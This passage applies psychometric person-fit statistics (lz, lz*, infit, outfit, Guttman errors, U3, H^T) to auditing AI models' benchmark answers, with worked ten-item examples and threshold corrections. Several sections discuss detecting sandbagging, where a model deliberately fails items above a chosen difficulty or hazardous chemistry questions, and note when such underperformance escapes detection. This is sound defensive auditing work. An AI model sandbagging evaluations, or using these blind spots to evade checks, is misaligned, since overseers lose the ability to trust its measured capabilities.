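E(l) = Σⱼ [Pⱼ log Pⱼ + (1 − Pⱼ) log(1 − Pⱼ)]

Var(l) = Σⱼ Pⱼ(1 − Pⱼ) · [log(Pⱼ/(1 − Pⱼ))]²

lz has a mean of about 0 and a standard deviation of about 1 among test-takers who answer as the item response model predicts. Drasgow and colleagues sorted 3,478 students into five groups by ability and found that between 4.7% and 7.2% of each group had a value below −1.64. A normal distribution has 5% below that point, so the standardised values were roughly comparable across abilities, unlike the raw values.

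### What each item contributes

Subtracting E(l) from l cancels several terms and leaves a form that is easier to read:

lz = Σⱼ (xⱼ − Pⱼ) · log(Pⱼ/(1 − Pⱼ)) / √( Σⱼ Pⱼ(1 − Pⱼ) · [log(Pⱼ/(1 − Pⱼ))]² )

The first factor in the numerator, xⱼ − Pⱼ, is the residual, the AI model's score on the item minus the score the item response model predicts. The second factor is a weight, which under the 2PL model equals aⱼ(θ − bⱼ), the item's discrimination times the difference between the AI model's ability and the item's difficulty.

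The weight is positive for items below the model's ability and negative for items above it. Failing an easy item or passing a hard one therefore lowers lz, while expected answers raise it slightly. An item at the model's ability has a weight of zero, so the answer to it doesn't affect the numerator. Armstrong, Stoumbos and colleagues (2007), in *On the Performance of the lZ Person-Fit Statistic*, point out that a test-taker could repeatedly pass items they had about a one-half chance of passing without looking aberrant.

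Discrimination affects both P and the weight, so an error in estimating it changes the numerator through both. The previous section described a model whose ability is one unit above an item's difficulty. If that model fails the item, the failure contributes −0.73 to the numerator when the discrimination is 1, but −3.93 when a calibrator has wrongly estimated it at 4.

For the ten-item test, the estimated ability is 0 and every discrimination is 1, so each item's weight is its difficulty with the sign reversed. The table gives each item's contribution to the numerator.

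| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 2.25 | 1.75 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.75 | −1.25 | −1.75 | −2.25 | |
| Orderly model | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 2.20 |
| Typical model | 0.21 | 0.26 | −0.97 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.11 | −0.51 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Odd model | −2.04 | −1.49 | −0.97 | 0.24 | 0.11 | −0.14 | −0.51 | −0.97 | 0.26 | 0.21 | −5.30 |

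The standard deviation is about 1.57. Dividing the sums by it gives an lz of about +1.40 for the orderly model, +0.13 for the typical model and −3.37 for the odd model.

The typical model gives two surprising answers, failing item 3 and passing item 7, and its eight expected answers slightly outweigh them. For the odd model, the failures on the three easiest items contribute −4.50 and the passes on items 6 to 8 contribute −1.62. Item 1 alone accounts for more than a third of the total.

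The test here is symmetric, so a pass on item 10 would lower lz exactly as much as a failure on item 1. Guessing breaks this symmetry on a multiple-choice benchmark. A model can guess the right answer to a very hard item, so a pass there is never very surprising, whereas a failure on a very easy item can be.

All three models passed five items, so they have the same estimated ability. De Gruijter (1989) explains in *A Note on the Standardization of a Fit Statistic* that, under the Rasch model, log-likelihoods at the same estimated ability differ only through the difficulties of the items passed. Those difficulties add up to −6.25 for the orderly model, −4.25 for the typical one and +1.25 for the odd one. The models' log-likelihoods, −2.95, −4.95 and −10.45, differ by the same amounts.

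De Gruijter also reports an objection by Molenaar and Hoijtink. The expected value and variance in lz are calculated over all possible patterns, 1,024 of them on a ten-item test. If a model passes five items, only 252 of these patterns have the same total score, and the others would have produced a different ability estimate. Molenaar and Hoijtink therefore preferred to compare a pattern only with others that have the same total score. The correction lz*, described in the section on thresholds, addresses the same problem by reducing the variance instead.

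De Gruijter also warns that the possible patterns differ little in probability when scores are very high or very low. On the ten-item test, the most probable pattern with five passes is about 270,000 times as likely as the least probable, but with nine passes the ratio is only 90. He recommends checking that patterns differ enough in probability before calling the least probable ones deviant. This advice is relevant to saturated benchmarks, where most strong models fail only a few items.

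### High positive values

A high positive lz means that the pattern follows the order of difficulty more closely than the item response model predicts. The orderly model's +1.40 is the highest value possible on the ten-item test at θ = 0 and is not unusual, but perfect order becomes suspicious on a longer test. If a benchmark had ten items at each of the ten difficulties, a model that passed the 50 easiest and failed the rest would have an lz of about +4.4.

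On ten items, as the first section showed, a strong model that sandbags by deliberately failing everything above a chosen difficulty looks just like an honest one. On a hundred items, an honest model should fail some easy items and pass some hard ones, so the lack of such answers is evidence of sandbagging, though an auditor who looks only for strongly negative lz values will miss it. To sandbag this way, the model must estimate roughly how hard each item was for the reference models, and any errors would bring lz back towards ordinary values.

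High lz values can also have more ordinary causes. If the calibration underestimated the item discriminations, which priors can cause, real models' answers will be more orderly than the parameters imply, and most of the cohort will have positive values. An auditor who sees this should suspect the calibration before any one model. A test that is badly matched to the examinees' ability can also raise lz. Armstrong and colleagues simulated weak examinees taking a test of very easy items and gave them extra correct answers. The examinees would probably have passed those items anyway, so lz rose instead of falling.

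### Estimating ability from answers that may be aberrant

The calculation above took θ = 0 as given, but the auditor has to estimate it from the same answers whose fit is in question. Maximum likelihood chooses the θ at which the log-likelihood is highest. Under the 2PL model this θ solves

Σⱼ aⱼ(xⱼ − Pⱼ(θ)) = 0,

which is the previous section's equation for the posterior mode without the pull of the prior. A third method, weighted likelihood, which Warm introduced in 1989, adds a small correction because maximum likelihood tends to give values that are too extreme.

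All three methods give 0 for five passes on the ten-item test, but they disagree at the ends of the scale. For a model that passes all ten items, the posterior mode is about 2, the weighted likelihood estimate is about 4, and the maximum likelihood estimate is infinite. The disagreement shrinks on longer tests. *Simplicity Above Elegance* (Sinharay, 2026) simulated tests of 12 to 1,200 items and found that the average estimates from all these methods approached the true abilities as the tests grew longer, though the posterior mode did so more slowly when the true ability was far from 0. On a benchmark with hundreds of items, the choice of method should therefore matter mainly for models that pass or fail nearly every item.

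Aberrant answers also change the ability estimate, which is a more serious problem. Suppose a model with a true ability of 2 would pass items 1 to 8 of the ten-item test if it tried, which is about the number expected at that ability. During the audit, it deliberately fails the three easiest items. Its answers are then the same as the odd model's, and its estimated ability drops to 0. The pattern's lz would be −6.1 at the true ability, because a model that strong almost never fails such easy items, but it is only −3.4 at the estimated ability.

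Maximum likelihood makes this problem about as bad as it can be, because it picks the θ that makes the observed answers most probable, and the auditor then checks whether those same answers are improbable. Armstrong and colleagues measured the effect on a simulated 121-item test with examinees of average ability. For each examinee, they picked 18 items at random and set the chance of a correct answer on those items to 20%. With the true ability, lz detected 84% of these examinees, but with the maximum likelihood estimate it detected 53%. Some of that loss occurred because lz flagged examinees less readily with the estimate, since the false alarm rate also fell, from 5.1% to 3.5%.

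Robust estimators reduce the pull by giving less weight to items far from the current estimate of θ, where one surprising answer has the most leverage. The biweight estimator multiplies each term of the maximum likelihood equation by

(1 − t²/16)², with t = aⱼ(θ − bⱼ),

and gives no weight at all to an item if t is above 4 or below −4. The Huber estimator is milder. It leaves items with t between −1 and 1 alone and divides the weight of any other item by the size of t. For the odd model's answers, the biweight estimate of ability is about 1.4 instead of 0, much closer to the true value of 2. The failures on easy items then look more surprising, and lz falls to about −4.9.

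A drawback of these estimators is that they discount distant items whether or not the answers were surprising. If all 200 items of a benchmark have difficulty 0 and discrimination 1, the biweight gives them all zero weight at θ = 4, so it cannot be used to confirm that a model is that strong. Robust estimates also vary differently from maximum likelihood estimates, and Sinharay derives a separate, longer variance formula for them. An auditor who switches to a robust estimator should therefore calculate the reference models' lz with the same estimator before setting a threshold.

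Armstrong and colleagues also suggest leaving suspicious answers out when estimating ability. For example, an auditor who suspects selective sandbagging on chemistry questions can estimate θ from the other items and then calculate how probable the chemistry answers are at that ability. But the suspicion has to be based on something other than the answers. If the auditor removes whichever answers look worst, the estimate of θ will be too high for almost any model, and the removed answers will therefore look aberrant.

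### Infit, outfit and the caution indices

Several other person-fit statistics have the same structure as lz. Sinharay writes the whole family as

Z = Σⱼ (xⱼ − Pⱼ)wⱼ / √( Σⱼ wⱼ² Pⱼ(1 − Pⱼ) ),

where each statistic has its own weights wⱼ. With wⱼ = log(Pⱼ/(1 − Pⱼ)), the formula gives lz.

The best-known statistics related to lz are the outfit and infit mean squares, which are common in work with the Rasch model. *TopicResponse* (2016) defines outfit as the average of the squared standardised residuals, where each residual is divided by its standard deviation, √(P(1 − P)). It defines infit, the information-weighted version, as the sum of the squared raw residuals divided by the sum of P(1 − P). Both have an expected value of 1, and high values indicate misfit.

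| | lz | Outfit | Infit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orderly model | +1.40 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Typical model | +0.13 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Odd model | −3.37 | 2.72 | 2.27 |

It may seem odd that averages of squares belong to a family of weighted sums. The reason is that a score can only be 0 or 1, and then

(x − P)² − P(1 − P) = (x − P)(1 − 2P)

holds exactly. The left side is an item's squared residual minus its expected value, and the right side is an ordinary residual with the weight 1 − 2P. That is infit's weight. Outfit's weight is the same quantity divided by P(1 − P). Their signs are opposite to those of lz, which is why misfit makes infit and outfit large and lz negative.

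In practice, the three statistics differ in how strongly they react to failures on items the model is almost certain to pass. Between an item that a model passes 75% of the time and one that it passes 99% of the time, infit's weight doubles, lz's grows fourfold and outfit's grows 37-fold. On a 200-item benchmark, one failure on an item with a 99% chance of success raises outfit by about 0.5. *TopicResponse* notes that outfit is sensitive to lucky guesses and careless mistakes. For language models, it would be just as sensitive to a judge that misscores one refusal. Infit is the least affected by such errors, but it also gives the least weight to the failures that are most informative if they are real, so lz is a reasonable compromise in this respect.

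Standardised residuals also help identify the items responsible for a low lz. According to *Rasch Analysis of the Mathematics Self Concept Questionnaire* (2018), analysts often start with values above 2. For the odd model, items 1 and 2 have standardised residuals of −3.1 and −2.4, and all other items fall between −2 and 2. An auditor would read the responses to those two items first.

Two caution indices that Tatsuoka proposed in 1984 also belong to the family. Their weights depend on how far an item's chance of success is above or below the average for the whole test. One index uses the group's chances of success, and the other uses the individual test-taker's.

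All these statistics test for misfit of any kind. Sinharay notes that a more specific test may detect a particular violation better. To detect selective sandbagging, an auditor could test whether a model has the same ability on two sets of items, such as hazardous and harmless chemistry questions, provided the auditor fixes the sets in advance.

### The name Zh, graded scores and several dimensions

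Some software reports lz as Zh. R Documentation's *Person fit statistics*, the manual page for the R item response package mirt, lists "Zh values" alongside infit and outfit. The name comes from Drasgow, Levine and Williams, who called their index z3 when they used the three-parameter model and zh when they used a "histogram" model, which gives each wrong option of a multiple-choice item its own probability. Amin (2013) asked about the label in *On Person Fit in mirt*, and the package's developer, Phil Chalmers, answered that the two are interchangeable in the general formula, so he had kept only one name.

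Chalmers added that the value of Zh depends on how ability is estimated. By default, mirt uses the posterior mean, which averages over the plausible values of θ instead of taking the most probable one. Two auditors with the same answers and item parameters can therefore get slightly different values of Zh if they use different estimators, so each should state which one they used. Zh is the uncorrected lz, not lz*.

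The log-likelihood can also handle grades other than pass and fail. If a judge grades responses from 1 to 5, each item contributes the logarithm of the probability of the grade it received, and the auditor again subtracts the expected value and divides by the standard deviation. More detail does not always help. In the experiments of Drasgow and colleagues, the version that considered which wrong option was chosen was better at finding scores that were too low, but worse at finding scores that were too high. Most ordinary students chose a few very improbable wrong options over 85 items, which made suspicious correct answers harder to detect.

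With several dimensions, θ becomes a list of abilities, and P depends on all of them. If the dimensions separate strictness on harmful requests from strictness on benign ones, a strict model would no longer look erratic merely because a test mixes the two. Sinharay lists corrected versions for graded scores and for several dimensions. Another version covers testlets, which are groups of items that share material and so violate local independence. It could suit benchmarks that contain many variants of the same prompt. Each extension adds parameters, which may be hard to estimate with fewer than 200 reference models.

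## Guttman errors and other indices that need only a difficulty order

The lz statistic needs a difficulty and a discrimination for every item, and the discriminations are hard to estimate with fewer than 200 reference models. Some indices need only the share of reference models that pass each item, which orders the items by difficulty without a fitted curve. Psychometricians call these indices nonparametric, and they call lz, infit and outfit parametric because those use the parameters of an item response model.

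### Counting errors

In 1944 Louis Guttman described a scale on which anyone who passes an item also passes every easier one. The total score on such a scale reveals the whole pattern, since a score of 5 can only mean that the test-taker passed the five easiest items. A Guttman error is a pair of items that breaks the rule, with the easier one failed and the harder one passed. The index G counts these pairs:

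G = Σ (1 − xᵢ) · xⱼ, summed over all pairs in which item i is easier than item j.

In the ten-item test, the orderly model makes no Guttman errors. The typical model makes four. It fails item 3 but passes the harder items 4, 5 and 7, which gives three errors, and it fails item 6 but passes item 7, which gives one more. The odd model fails items 1, 2 and 3 and passes five harder items, so it makes 15 errors. The Rasch model predicts an average of 3.8 errors for a model that passes five items of this test.

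Neighbouring difficulties in the test are 0.5 apart, so each Guttman error lowers the log-likelihood by exactly 0.5. Among models with five passes, G therefore ranks the patterns as lz does.

The match disappears when the items are unevenly spaced, because G ignores the size of the gap between two items. *Aberrant Response Patterns and Person-Fit Statistics* lists this as one of the index's two main drawbacks, along with the lack of an agreed critical value. Suppose a model passes an item that 50% of the reference models pass, but fails an easier one. This counts as one error whether the easier item has a pass rate of 99% or 51%.

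Tied pass rates are a further problem on benchmarks, because tied items have no difficulty order among themselves. OR-Bench-Hard has 1,318 usable items and at most 192 reference models, so on average at least six or seven items share each pass rate. *Diagnosing Person Misfit* points out that ties also affect a related index, Sato's caution index, raising it for reasons unrelated to misfit. An auditor can avoid the problem by counting only pairs of items with different pass rates.

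### Norming by score

The largest possible number of Guttman errors depends on the score. A model that passes x of n items makes the most errors when it passes the x hardest, which gives x(n − x) errors. On the ten-item test, the maximum is 25 for a score of 5 and 9 for a score of 9. On a 200-item benchmark, it is 10,000 for a score of 100 and 1,900 for a score of 190. A single cutoff for the raw count would therefore flag mostly models with middling scores.

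The normed index divides by the maximum:

G* = G / (x(n − x))

It runs from 0 for a perfect Guttman pattern to 1 for a completely reversed one. The three models in the ten-item test have values of 0, 0.16 and 0.60. The index is undefined for a model that passes every item or none, because the maximum is then zero.

Norming gives the index the same range at every score, but its spread among ordinary models still depends on the score. Under the Rasch model, G* on the ten-item test averages about 0.15 for models that pass five items and 0.16 for those that pass nine. However, G* exceeds 0.5 for about 1.2% of ordinary models with five passes and 7.6% of those with nine. A model with nine passes has only one failure, so its G* depends entirely on which item it failed.

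Long benchmarks have the same problem when they are saturated. A model that fails only the easiest and the hardest of 200 items has a G* of 0.50. If the failure on the easiest item was a judge's scoring error, the true value is 0. An auditor should compare a model's G* with the values of reference models that have similar scores.

### U3 and H^T

Van der Flier's U3 takes the gaps between items into account. It gives each item a weight equal to the log-odds of its pass rate πⱼ among the reference models:

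wⱼ = log(πⱼ / (1 − πⱼ))

Let W be the sum of these weights over the items the model passed. W_max is the sum for the same number of easiest items, and W_min is the sum for the same number of hardest items. Then

U3 = (W_max − W) / (W_max − W_min).

U3 also runs from 0 for a perfect Guttman pattern to 1 for a reversed one. It weights items by their log-odds. The same formula would give G* if the weights were the items' difficulty ranks, with the hardest item ranked 1, so the two indices can differ when the log-odds are unevenly spaced.

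For example, suppose that four items have pass rates of 99%, 60%, 55% and 50%. One model passes only the first and last items, and another passes only the middle two. Both make two Guttman errors and have a G* of 0.50. But U3 is 0.08 for the first model, whose answers are barely surprising, and 0.92 for the second, which failed an item that almost every reference model passes.

This sensitivity is a drawback when the cohort is small. An item that 169 of 170 reference models pass has a weight of 5.1. If one more model had failed it, the weight would be 4.4, while G would hardly change.

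The name U3 sometimes refers to a different formula. *Aberrant Responding in Hypothesis Testing* (Sideridis and Alghamdi, 2025) gives one under which a consistent person scores close to 0.5 and both extremes indicate misfit. Applying a cutoff meant for one version to the other would produce meaningless flags.

H^T, which Sijtsma proposed in 1986, compares a model's pattern with those of the other test-takers. Let pₙ be the share of items that model n passes, and pₙₘ the share that models n and m both pass. Then

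H^T(n) = Σₘ (pₙₘ − pₙpₘ) / Σₘ min(pₙ(1 − pₘ), pₘ(1 − pₙ)),

where both sums run over all the other models m. Each term in the numerator is the covariance between two models' answers, and each term in the denominator is the largest covariance that their two scores allow. As Linacre (2012) explains in *A Comment on the HT Person Fit Statistic*, H^T is positive when a person's answers agree with everyone else's, close to zero when they are random, and negative when they run against the others'. Low values therefore indicate misfit, as with lz.

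The numerator of H^T sums a model's covariances with every other model, which equals a single covariance with their summed answers. It therefore depends on the other models only through their pass rate on each item. Among models with the same score, H^T ranks patterns by the sum of the pass rates of the items passed. Because it weights items by pass rate, while U3 weights them by log-odds, it reacts less than U3 to failures on items that nearly every model passes. An auditor needs only the pass rates and the reference models' total scores to calculate H^T.

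The table gives the four indices for the ten-item test, assuming a large reference cohort with normally distributed abilities.

| | G | G* | U3 | H^T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orderly model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.68 |
| Typical model | 4 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| Odd model | 15 | 0.60 | 0.60 | −0.15 |

U3 agrees with G* here because the items are evenly spaced. Tendeiro's *Package 'PerFit'*, the manual for an R package, lists U3, H^T and similar statistics, so an auditor doesn't have to program them.

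### The person response function

A single number can show that an answer pattern is odd, but the person response function also shows where. It plots one test-taker's chance of passing an item against the item's difficulty, and the curve should fall or stay flat as items get harder. Trabin and Weiss plotted these curves for their vocabulary test, using difficulties from an item response model. *The person response function as a tool in person-fit research* (Sijtsma and Meijer, 2001) replaced those difficulties with the share of people who fail each item, so the curve needs no fitted model.

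To estimate the curve, an auditor sorts the items by pass rate, cuts them into groups of equal size, and calculates the model's pass rate in each group. For the ten-item test in groups of two, this gives:

| Items | 1–2 | 3–4 | 5–6 | 7–8 | 9–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orderly model | 100% | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Typical model | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Odd model | 0% | 50% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

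The odd model's curve rises from 0% to 100% before it falls, so the misfit is at the easy end.

With groups this small, a rise could be due to chance, so Sijtsma and Meijer derived a significance test for it. In their example, someone passes 3 of the 10 easiest items and 8 of the next 10. If all 20 items were equally hard, the 11 passes would be spread at random over the two groups, and the probability of 3 or fewer in the first group would be 0.035. Because the first group is easier, the probability is at most 0.035, so the rise is significant at the 5% level.

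The test is conservative and examines only part of the answer pattern at a time, and it usually detects less than a statistic that uses the whole pattern. Sijtsma and Meijer simulated careless people on a 40-item Rasch test by lowering their chance of passing each of the five easiest items to 25%. Among people of average ability, ZU3, a standardised version of U3, detected 63% of the careless cases. The response-function test detected 30% with groups of five items, 5% with groups of ten, and none with groups of twenty, because larger groups combine the five affected items with more unaffected ones. On 80-item tests, the response-function test sometimes detected more than ZU3, when the items' pass rates were close together and even able people had a sizeable chance of failing.

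Sijtsma and Meijer suggest two uses. Someone who already suspects a certain part of the test can check it directly. Otherwise, they can flag patterns with ZU3 and then look at the curves of the flagged patterns, trying several group sizes. Trying many sizes and places makes a spurious rise more likely, so a rise found this way is a reason to investigate further.

The shape of a language model's curve can also hint at a cause. If the model deliberately fails every item above some difficulty, its curve should drop more steeply than those of the reference models. If it fails a random fifth of all items, the curve should keep roughly its usual shape but level off near 80% on the easy items. If it fails one topic, the curve may look normal, because questions on that topic can be spread over all difficulties. The auditor would then need separate curves for that topic and for the other items.

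### When the order depends on ability

All these indices assume that the items have the same order of difficulty for every test-taker. Sijtsma and Meijer call this an invariant item ordering. The Rasch model guarantees it, but the 2PL does not, because the curves of two items with different discriminations cross.

Suppose item A has a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 0.3, and item B has a difficulty of 0.5 and a discrimination of 3. In a cohort with normally distributed abilities, about half the models pass A and a third pass B, so A ranks as the easier item. But a strong model at θ = 2 passes A 65% of the time and B 99% of the time. It has a 35% chance of failing A and passing B, which counts as a Guttman error, and a 0.7% chance of the reverse. A strong model can therefore collect Guttman errors on pairs like this even when its answers fit the 2PL.

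Sijtsma and Meijer tested how much crossing curves matter by drawing discriminations at random between 0.8 and 1.2. Detection rates changed by no more than about 0.01. But this is a mild violation compared with the roughly tenfold spread of discriminations within each of the safety benchmarks.

U3 and H^T handle the problem somewhat better than G does. Low discrimination pulls an item's pass rate towards 50%, which gives the item a U3 weight close to zero. For a model near the cohort's average ability, U3 weights resemble those of lz, which takes discrimination into account explicitly. For models far from the average, U3 weights become misleading. One remedy is to calculate pass rates only among reference models with scores similar to the tested model's, but with 170 models that may leave only 20 or 30.

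Parametric statistics have a similar weakness. According to the simulation study *Performance of Person-Fit Statistics Under Model Misspecification*, their false-positive rates may be greatly inflated at particular abilities when the item response model is wrong. Fitting a 2PL model to a benchmark where guessing is common could have this effect. A nonparametric index avoids this error because it assumes no particular curve, but guessing still adds Guttman errors.

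### Karabatsos's comparison of 36 statistics

The best-known evidence on which person-fit statistic detects the most aberrant test-takers comes from a 2003 simulation by Karabatsos. He compared 36 statistics on five types of aberrant test-taker and on short, medium and long tests.

Later authors disagree about which of the 36 statistics performed best. Sideridis and Alghamdi report that U3 had the highest predictive ability, but Linacre quotes Karabatsos's own conclusion that H^T was the best overall, and among the best for each of the five types and at each test length. The direct quotation should settle the matter in favour of H^T. Karabatsos also recommended treating an H^T of 0.22 or less as aberrant, which would flag only the odd model in the ten-item test. Linacre doubts that one critical value suits every dataset and suggests finding the value for each with a small simulation.

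Other simulations also favour H^T. *Adjusted Rasch person fit statistics* compared it with four parametric statistics, including lz (under the name Z3), on simulated Rasch data. H^T detected substantially more aberrant patterns than any of the four on tests of 20 and 30 items, but not on tests of 10.

H^T's advantage on data that follow the Rasch model is surprising, because a parametric statistic has the correct curves there. Among people with the same score, lz ranks patterns by the difficulties of the items passed, U3 by their log-odds and H^T by their pass rates. These rankings are usually close. A large advantage for H^T therefore probably comes from how it compares people with different scores, which depends on the abilities of the ordinary and aberrant people in the simulation.

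Karabatsos's overall ranking has also drawn criticism. In *Are the Nonparametric Person-Fit Statistics More Powerful Than Their Parametric Counterparts?*, Sinharay (2017) revisited the simulations using 60 simulated cases and measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen aberrant person looks more aberrant on the statistic than a randomly chosen ordinary one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

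According to the notes to the code for that article, Educational Testing Service's *Person_fit_analysis* (2017), Karabatsos's method of computing an overall AUC is inappropriate. The code instead combines the 60 results with the DerSimonian–Laird method, a meta-analysis technique that allows the true AUC to differ from case to case. The objection is to the summary across conditions, so H^T may still perform best in many individual conditions. On real test data, H^T has not clearly outperformed a popular parametric statistic.

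### Evidence from careless answers

Simulated carelessness may also be easier to detect than real carelessness. *Careless responding detection revisited* (Goldammer, Stöckli and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier experiment in which detection rates were much lower for people's careless answers than for random answers from a computer. The 2024 paper's own experiments used people.

In the first of these, 357 conscripts watched a five-minute video of an actor playing an officer candidate and then rated him on a 60-item personality questionnaire. The researchers randomly assigned them to answer carefully throughout, carelessly on the last third of the items, or carelessly throughout. They told the careless groups to finish quickly without being caught. The table gives the AUC for distinguishing each careless group from the careful one.

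| Index | Careless on the last third | Careless throughout |
|---|---|---|
| G*, graded version | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| lz, graded version | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| H^T | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Infit | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Outfit | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Correlation with the average pattern | 0.78 | 0.85 |

Counting Guttman errors worked as well as lz to two decimal places. The margins of error are about ±0.06, so most differences within a column are too small to rank the statistics with confidence. Still, the correlation between a person's answers and the group's average answers was the best of the six statistics at detecting full carelessness, which is more evidence that a fitted item response model is not essential.

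G*, lz, infit and outfit detected partial carelessness better than full carelessness, while H^T did about equally well on both. This may be encouraging for detecting selective sandbagging, where a model also answers part of the test normally. The analogy is loose, because the conscripts answered on a six-point scale and careless people ignore a question's content, which a sandbagging model may read closely.

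The indices can also disagree about the same people. In *Confidence in mathematics is confounded by responses to reverse-coded items*, Antoniou and Alghamdi (2024) analysed Saudi eighth-graders' answers to a nine-item questionnaire. They identified two groups, together about 9% of the sample, who answered positively and negatively worded statements the same way, in effect agreeing both that they were good at mathematics and that it was not their strength. The average number of Guttman errors exceeded its cutoff of about 45 in both groups, but in one group the average U3 and lz* (a corrected lz) did not reach their cutoffs for misfit. The Guttman error count was not adjusted for total score, which may explain part of the disagreement.

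### Choosing between the two kinds

An auditor should care more about the size and quality of the calibration than about the small differences in these comparisons. With a few dozen reference models, 2PL discriminations are too noisy to rely on, and U3 or H^T makes better use of the data. With several hundred varied models, an auditor can use lz, which handles item response curves that cross and can give a sensible value to a model far from the cohort's average.

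The nonparametric indices lack a simple null distribution. The distribution of G* depends on the score and the spacing of the item difficulties, and that of H^T also depends on the other models in the cohort. Van der Flier's ZU3 should follow a standard normal distribution on very long tests, but the accuracy of that approximation needs checking at a given test length. For the other indices, an auditor has to set the cutoff using simulation or the reference models.

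Calculating both kinds of index takes very little computation once the answers are collected. If only lz flags a model, the auditor should look at the few items that lower lz most, because overestimating one item's discrimination can be enough to cause the flag. If only U3 flags a model, crossing item response curves are a likely cause, especially when the model is much stronger or weaker than the cohort.

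## Setting the threshold for a flag

The odd model in the ten-item test has an lz of −3.37, but that justifies a flag only if ordinary models rarely score that low. The null distribution of a person-fit statistic is its distribution among test-takers who answer as the item response model predicts. A threshold cuts off one tail of that distribution, and the share of ordinary models in the tail is the false-positive rate. An auditor can take the null distribution from theory, simulate it, or use the reference models' observed values.

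In *An Examination of Different Methods of Setting Cutoff Values*, Mousavi, Cui and Rogers (2019) used a simulation to compare four ways of setting cutoffs for lz*, U3 and H^T. False-positive rates and detection rates tended to differ between methods.

### Correcting lz for an estimated ability

The simplest approach treats lz as standard normal. Chen, Liu and Liu (2026), in "A Two-Step Method Based on lz*, for Identifying Effortful Respondents", give the usual rule, which flags any respondent whose lz is below −1.645, for a false-positive rate of 5%. That rate would be accurate on a long test if the auditor knew each model's true ability. In practice the auditor estimates ability from the same answers, and the estimate adjusts to fit them, so lz varies less than a standard normal variable.

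Snijders derived a correction in 2001. Sinharay gives it a simpler form, in a version of October 2026 that fixes an error in the journal article. Let W be the numerator of lz, the sum of (x − P)w over all items, where w = log(P/(1 − P)). At the true ability θ its mean is 0 and its variance is Σ w²P(1 − P). Replacing θ with the estimate θ̂ changes every P, and on a long test

W(θ̂) ≈ W(θ) − (θ̂ − θ) · Σ P′w,

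where P′ is the rate at which the chance of passing rises with ability. Under the 2PL model P′ = aP(1 − P). The error in the estimate comes from the same residuals as W:

θ̂ − θ ≈ Σ a(x − P) / I(θ), with I(θ) = Σ a²P(1 − P).

I(θ) is the information that the whole test gives about ability. Substituting the second line into the first gives

W(θ̂) ≈ Σ (x − P)(w − ca), with c = Σ P′w / I(θ).

The answers are independent at a given ability, so the variance of this sum is the sum of the variances of its terms. Multiplying out the square leaves

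Var(W(θ̂)) ≈ Σ w²P(1 − P) − (Σ P′w)² / I(θ).

Dividing W by the square root of this smaller variance, calculated at θ̂, gives lz*.

Estimating ability removes the variation in W that ability can explain. Suppose a model's ability is above the difficulty of most items, and by bad luck it fails a few more than expected. The failures lower W, but they also lower the estimated ability, which makes them less surprising, so W falls less than it would if it were computed from the model's true ability.

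On the ten-item test, a model at θ = 0 has as many items above its ability as below, so Σ P′w is exactly 0 and the correction is zero. At θ = 1.5, Σ P′w is 0.99 and I(θ) is 1.43, so the correction lowers the variance by 0.68, from 2.49 to 1.81. The true standard deviation of lz at θ = 1.5 is therefore √(1.81/2.49), about 0.85.

| Ability | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of W with known ability | 2.46 | 2.45 | 2.49 | 2.62 |
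| Reduction from estimating ability | 0 | 0.30 | 0.68 | 1.20 |
| True standard deviation of lz | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Ordinary models below −1.645 | 5.0% | 4.0% | 2.7% | 1.3% |

The last row assumes a normal distribution, which is a rough approximation for ten items. With uncorrected lz, a nominal 5% test flags about half as many ordinary models as it should at θ = 1.5, and a quarter as many at θ = 2. It also misses aberrant models. A model at θ = 1.5 with an lz of −1.5 is not flagged, but it would be with lz*, which is −1.76.

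The distance between items and ability matters. If all items had the same difficulty and discrimination, for example, the correction would remove the entire variance, because answers to equally difficult items have no order to violate. A saturated benchmark comes close to this for a strong model, so uncorrected lz values will bunch near 0 and few models will fall below −1.645, however they answer.

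Many textbooks and programs, including the PerFit package, also subtract a small term from W when ability is not estimated by maximum likelihood. Sinharay argues that the term is unnecessary, because it becomes negligible on long tests, and that it can cause false alarms on short ones. In simulations at a nominal 1% level with weighted likelihood estimates, PerFit's version flagged 1.6% of ordinary examinees on a 12-item test and 1.3% on a 72-item test. Without the term, the rates were 1.2% and 1.1%. For a benchmark with hundreds of items, the difference should seldom matter.

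### Skewness

lz* corrects the spread of lz but not its shape. Gorney, Sinharay and Eckerly (2024), in *Efficient Corrections for Standardized Person-Fit Statistics*, simulated a million response patterns at each of three test lengths, 12, 36 and 72 items. Among ordinary examinees, lz had a long tail of low values, which was longest on the shortest tests. Very low values are therefore more common than a normal curve predicts, and lz* flags too many ordinary examinees at strict levels such as 1%.

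The ten-item test is short enough that the effect can be calculated exactly. The odd model makes 15 Guttman errors. Under the Rasch model, an ordinary model with five passes makes 15 or more about once in 280 cases. Under the normal curve, the chance of an lz of −3.37 or lower is about one in 2,700, so relying on it exaggerates the evidence nearly tenfold.

Gorney and colleagues combine lz* with three older corrections for skewness. The simplest replaces lz* with

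lz* − γ((lz*)² − 1)/12,

where γ is the skewness of W. At θ = 0 on the ten-item test, γ is about −0.77 and the formula turns −3.37 into −2.71. The normal curve puts the chance of a value that low at about one in 290, which nearly matches the exact answer. In their simulations, a correction based on the chi-square distribution removed more of the skewness than this one did.

Skewness is inversely proportional to the square root of the test length, so it would be about −0.17 on a 200-item version of the same test. It effectively shrinks more slowly when a benchmark is saturated, because a few rare failures then account for most of the variation in lz. To check whether the skewness is large enough to matter, the auditor can calculate γ at the suspect model's ability level.

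### Simulating the null distribution

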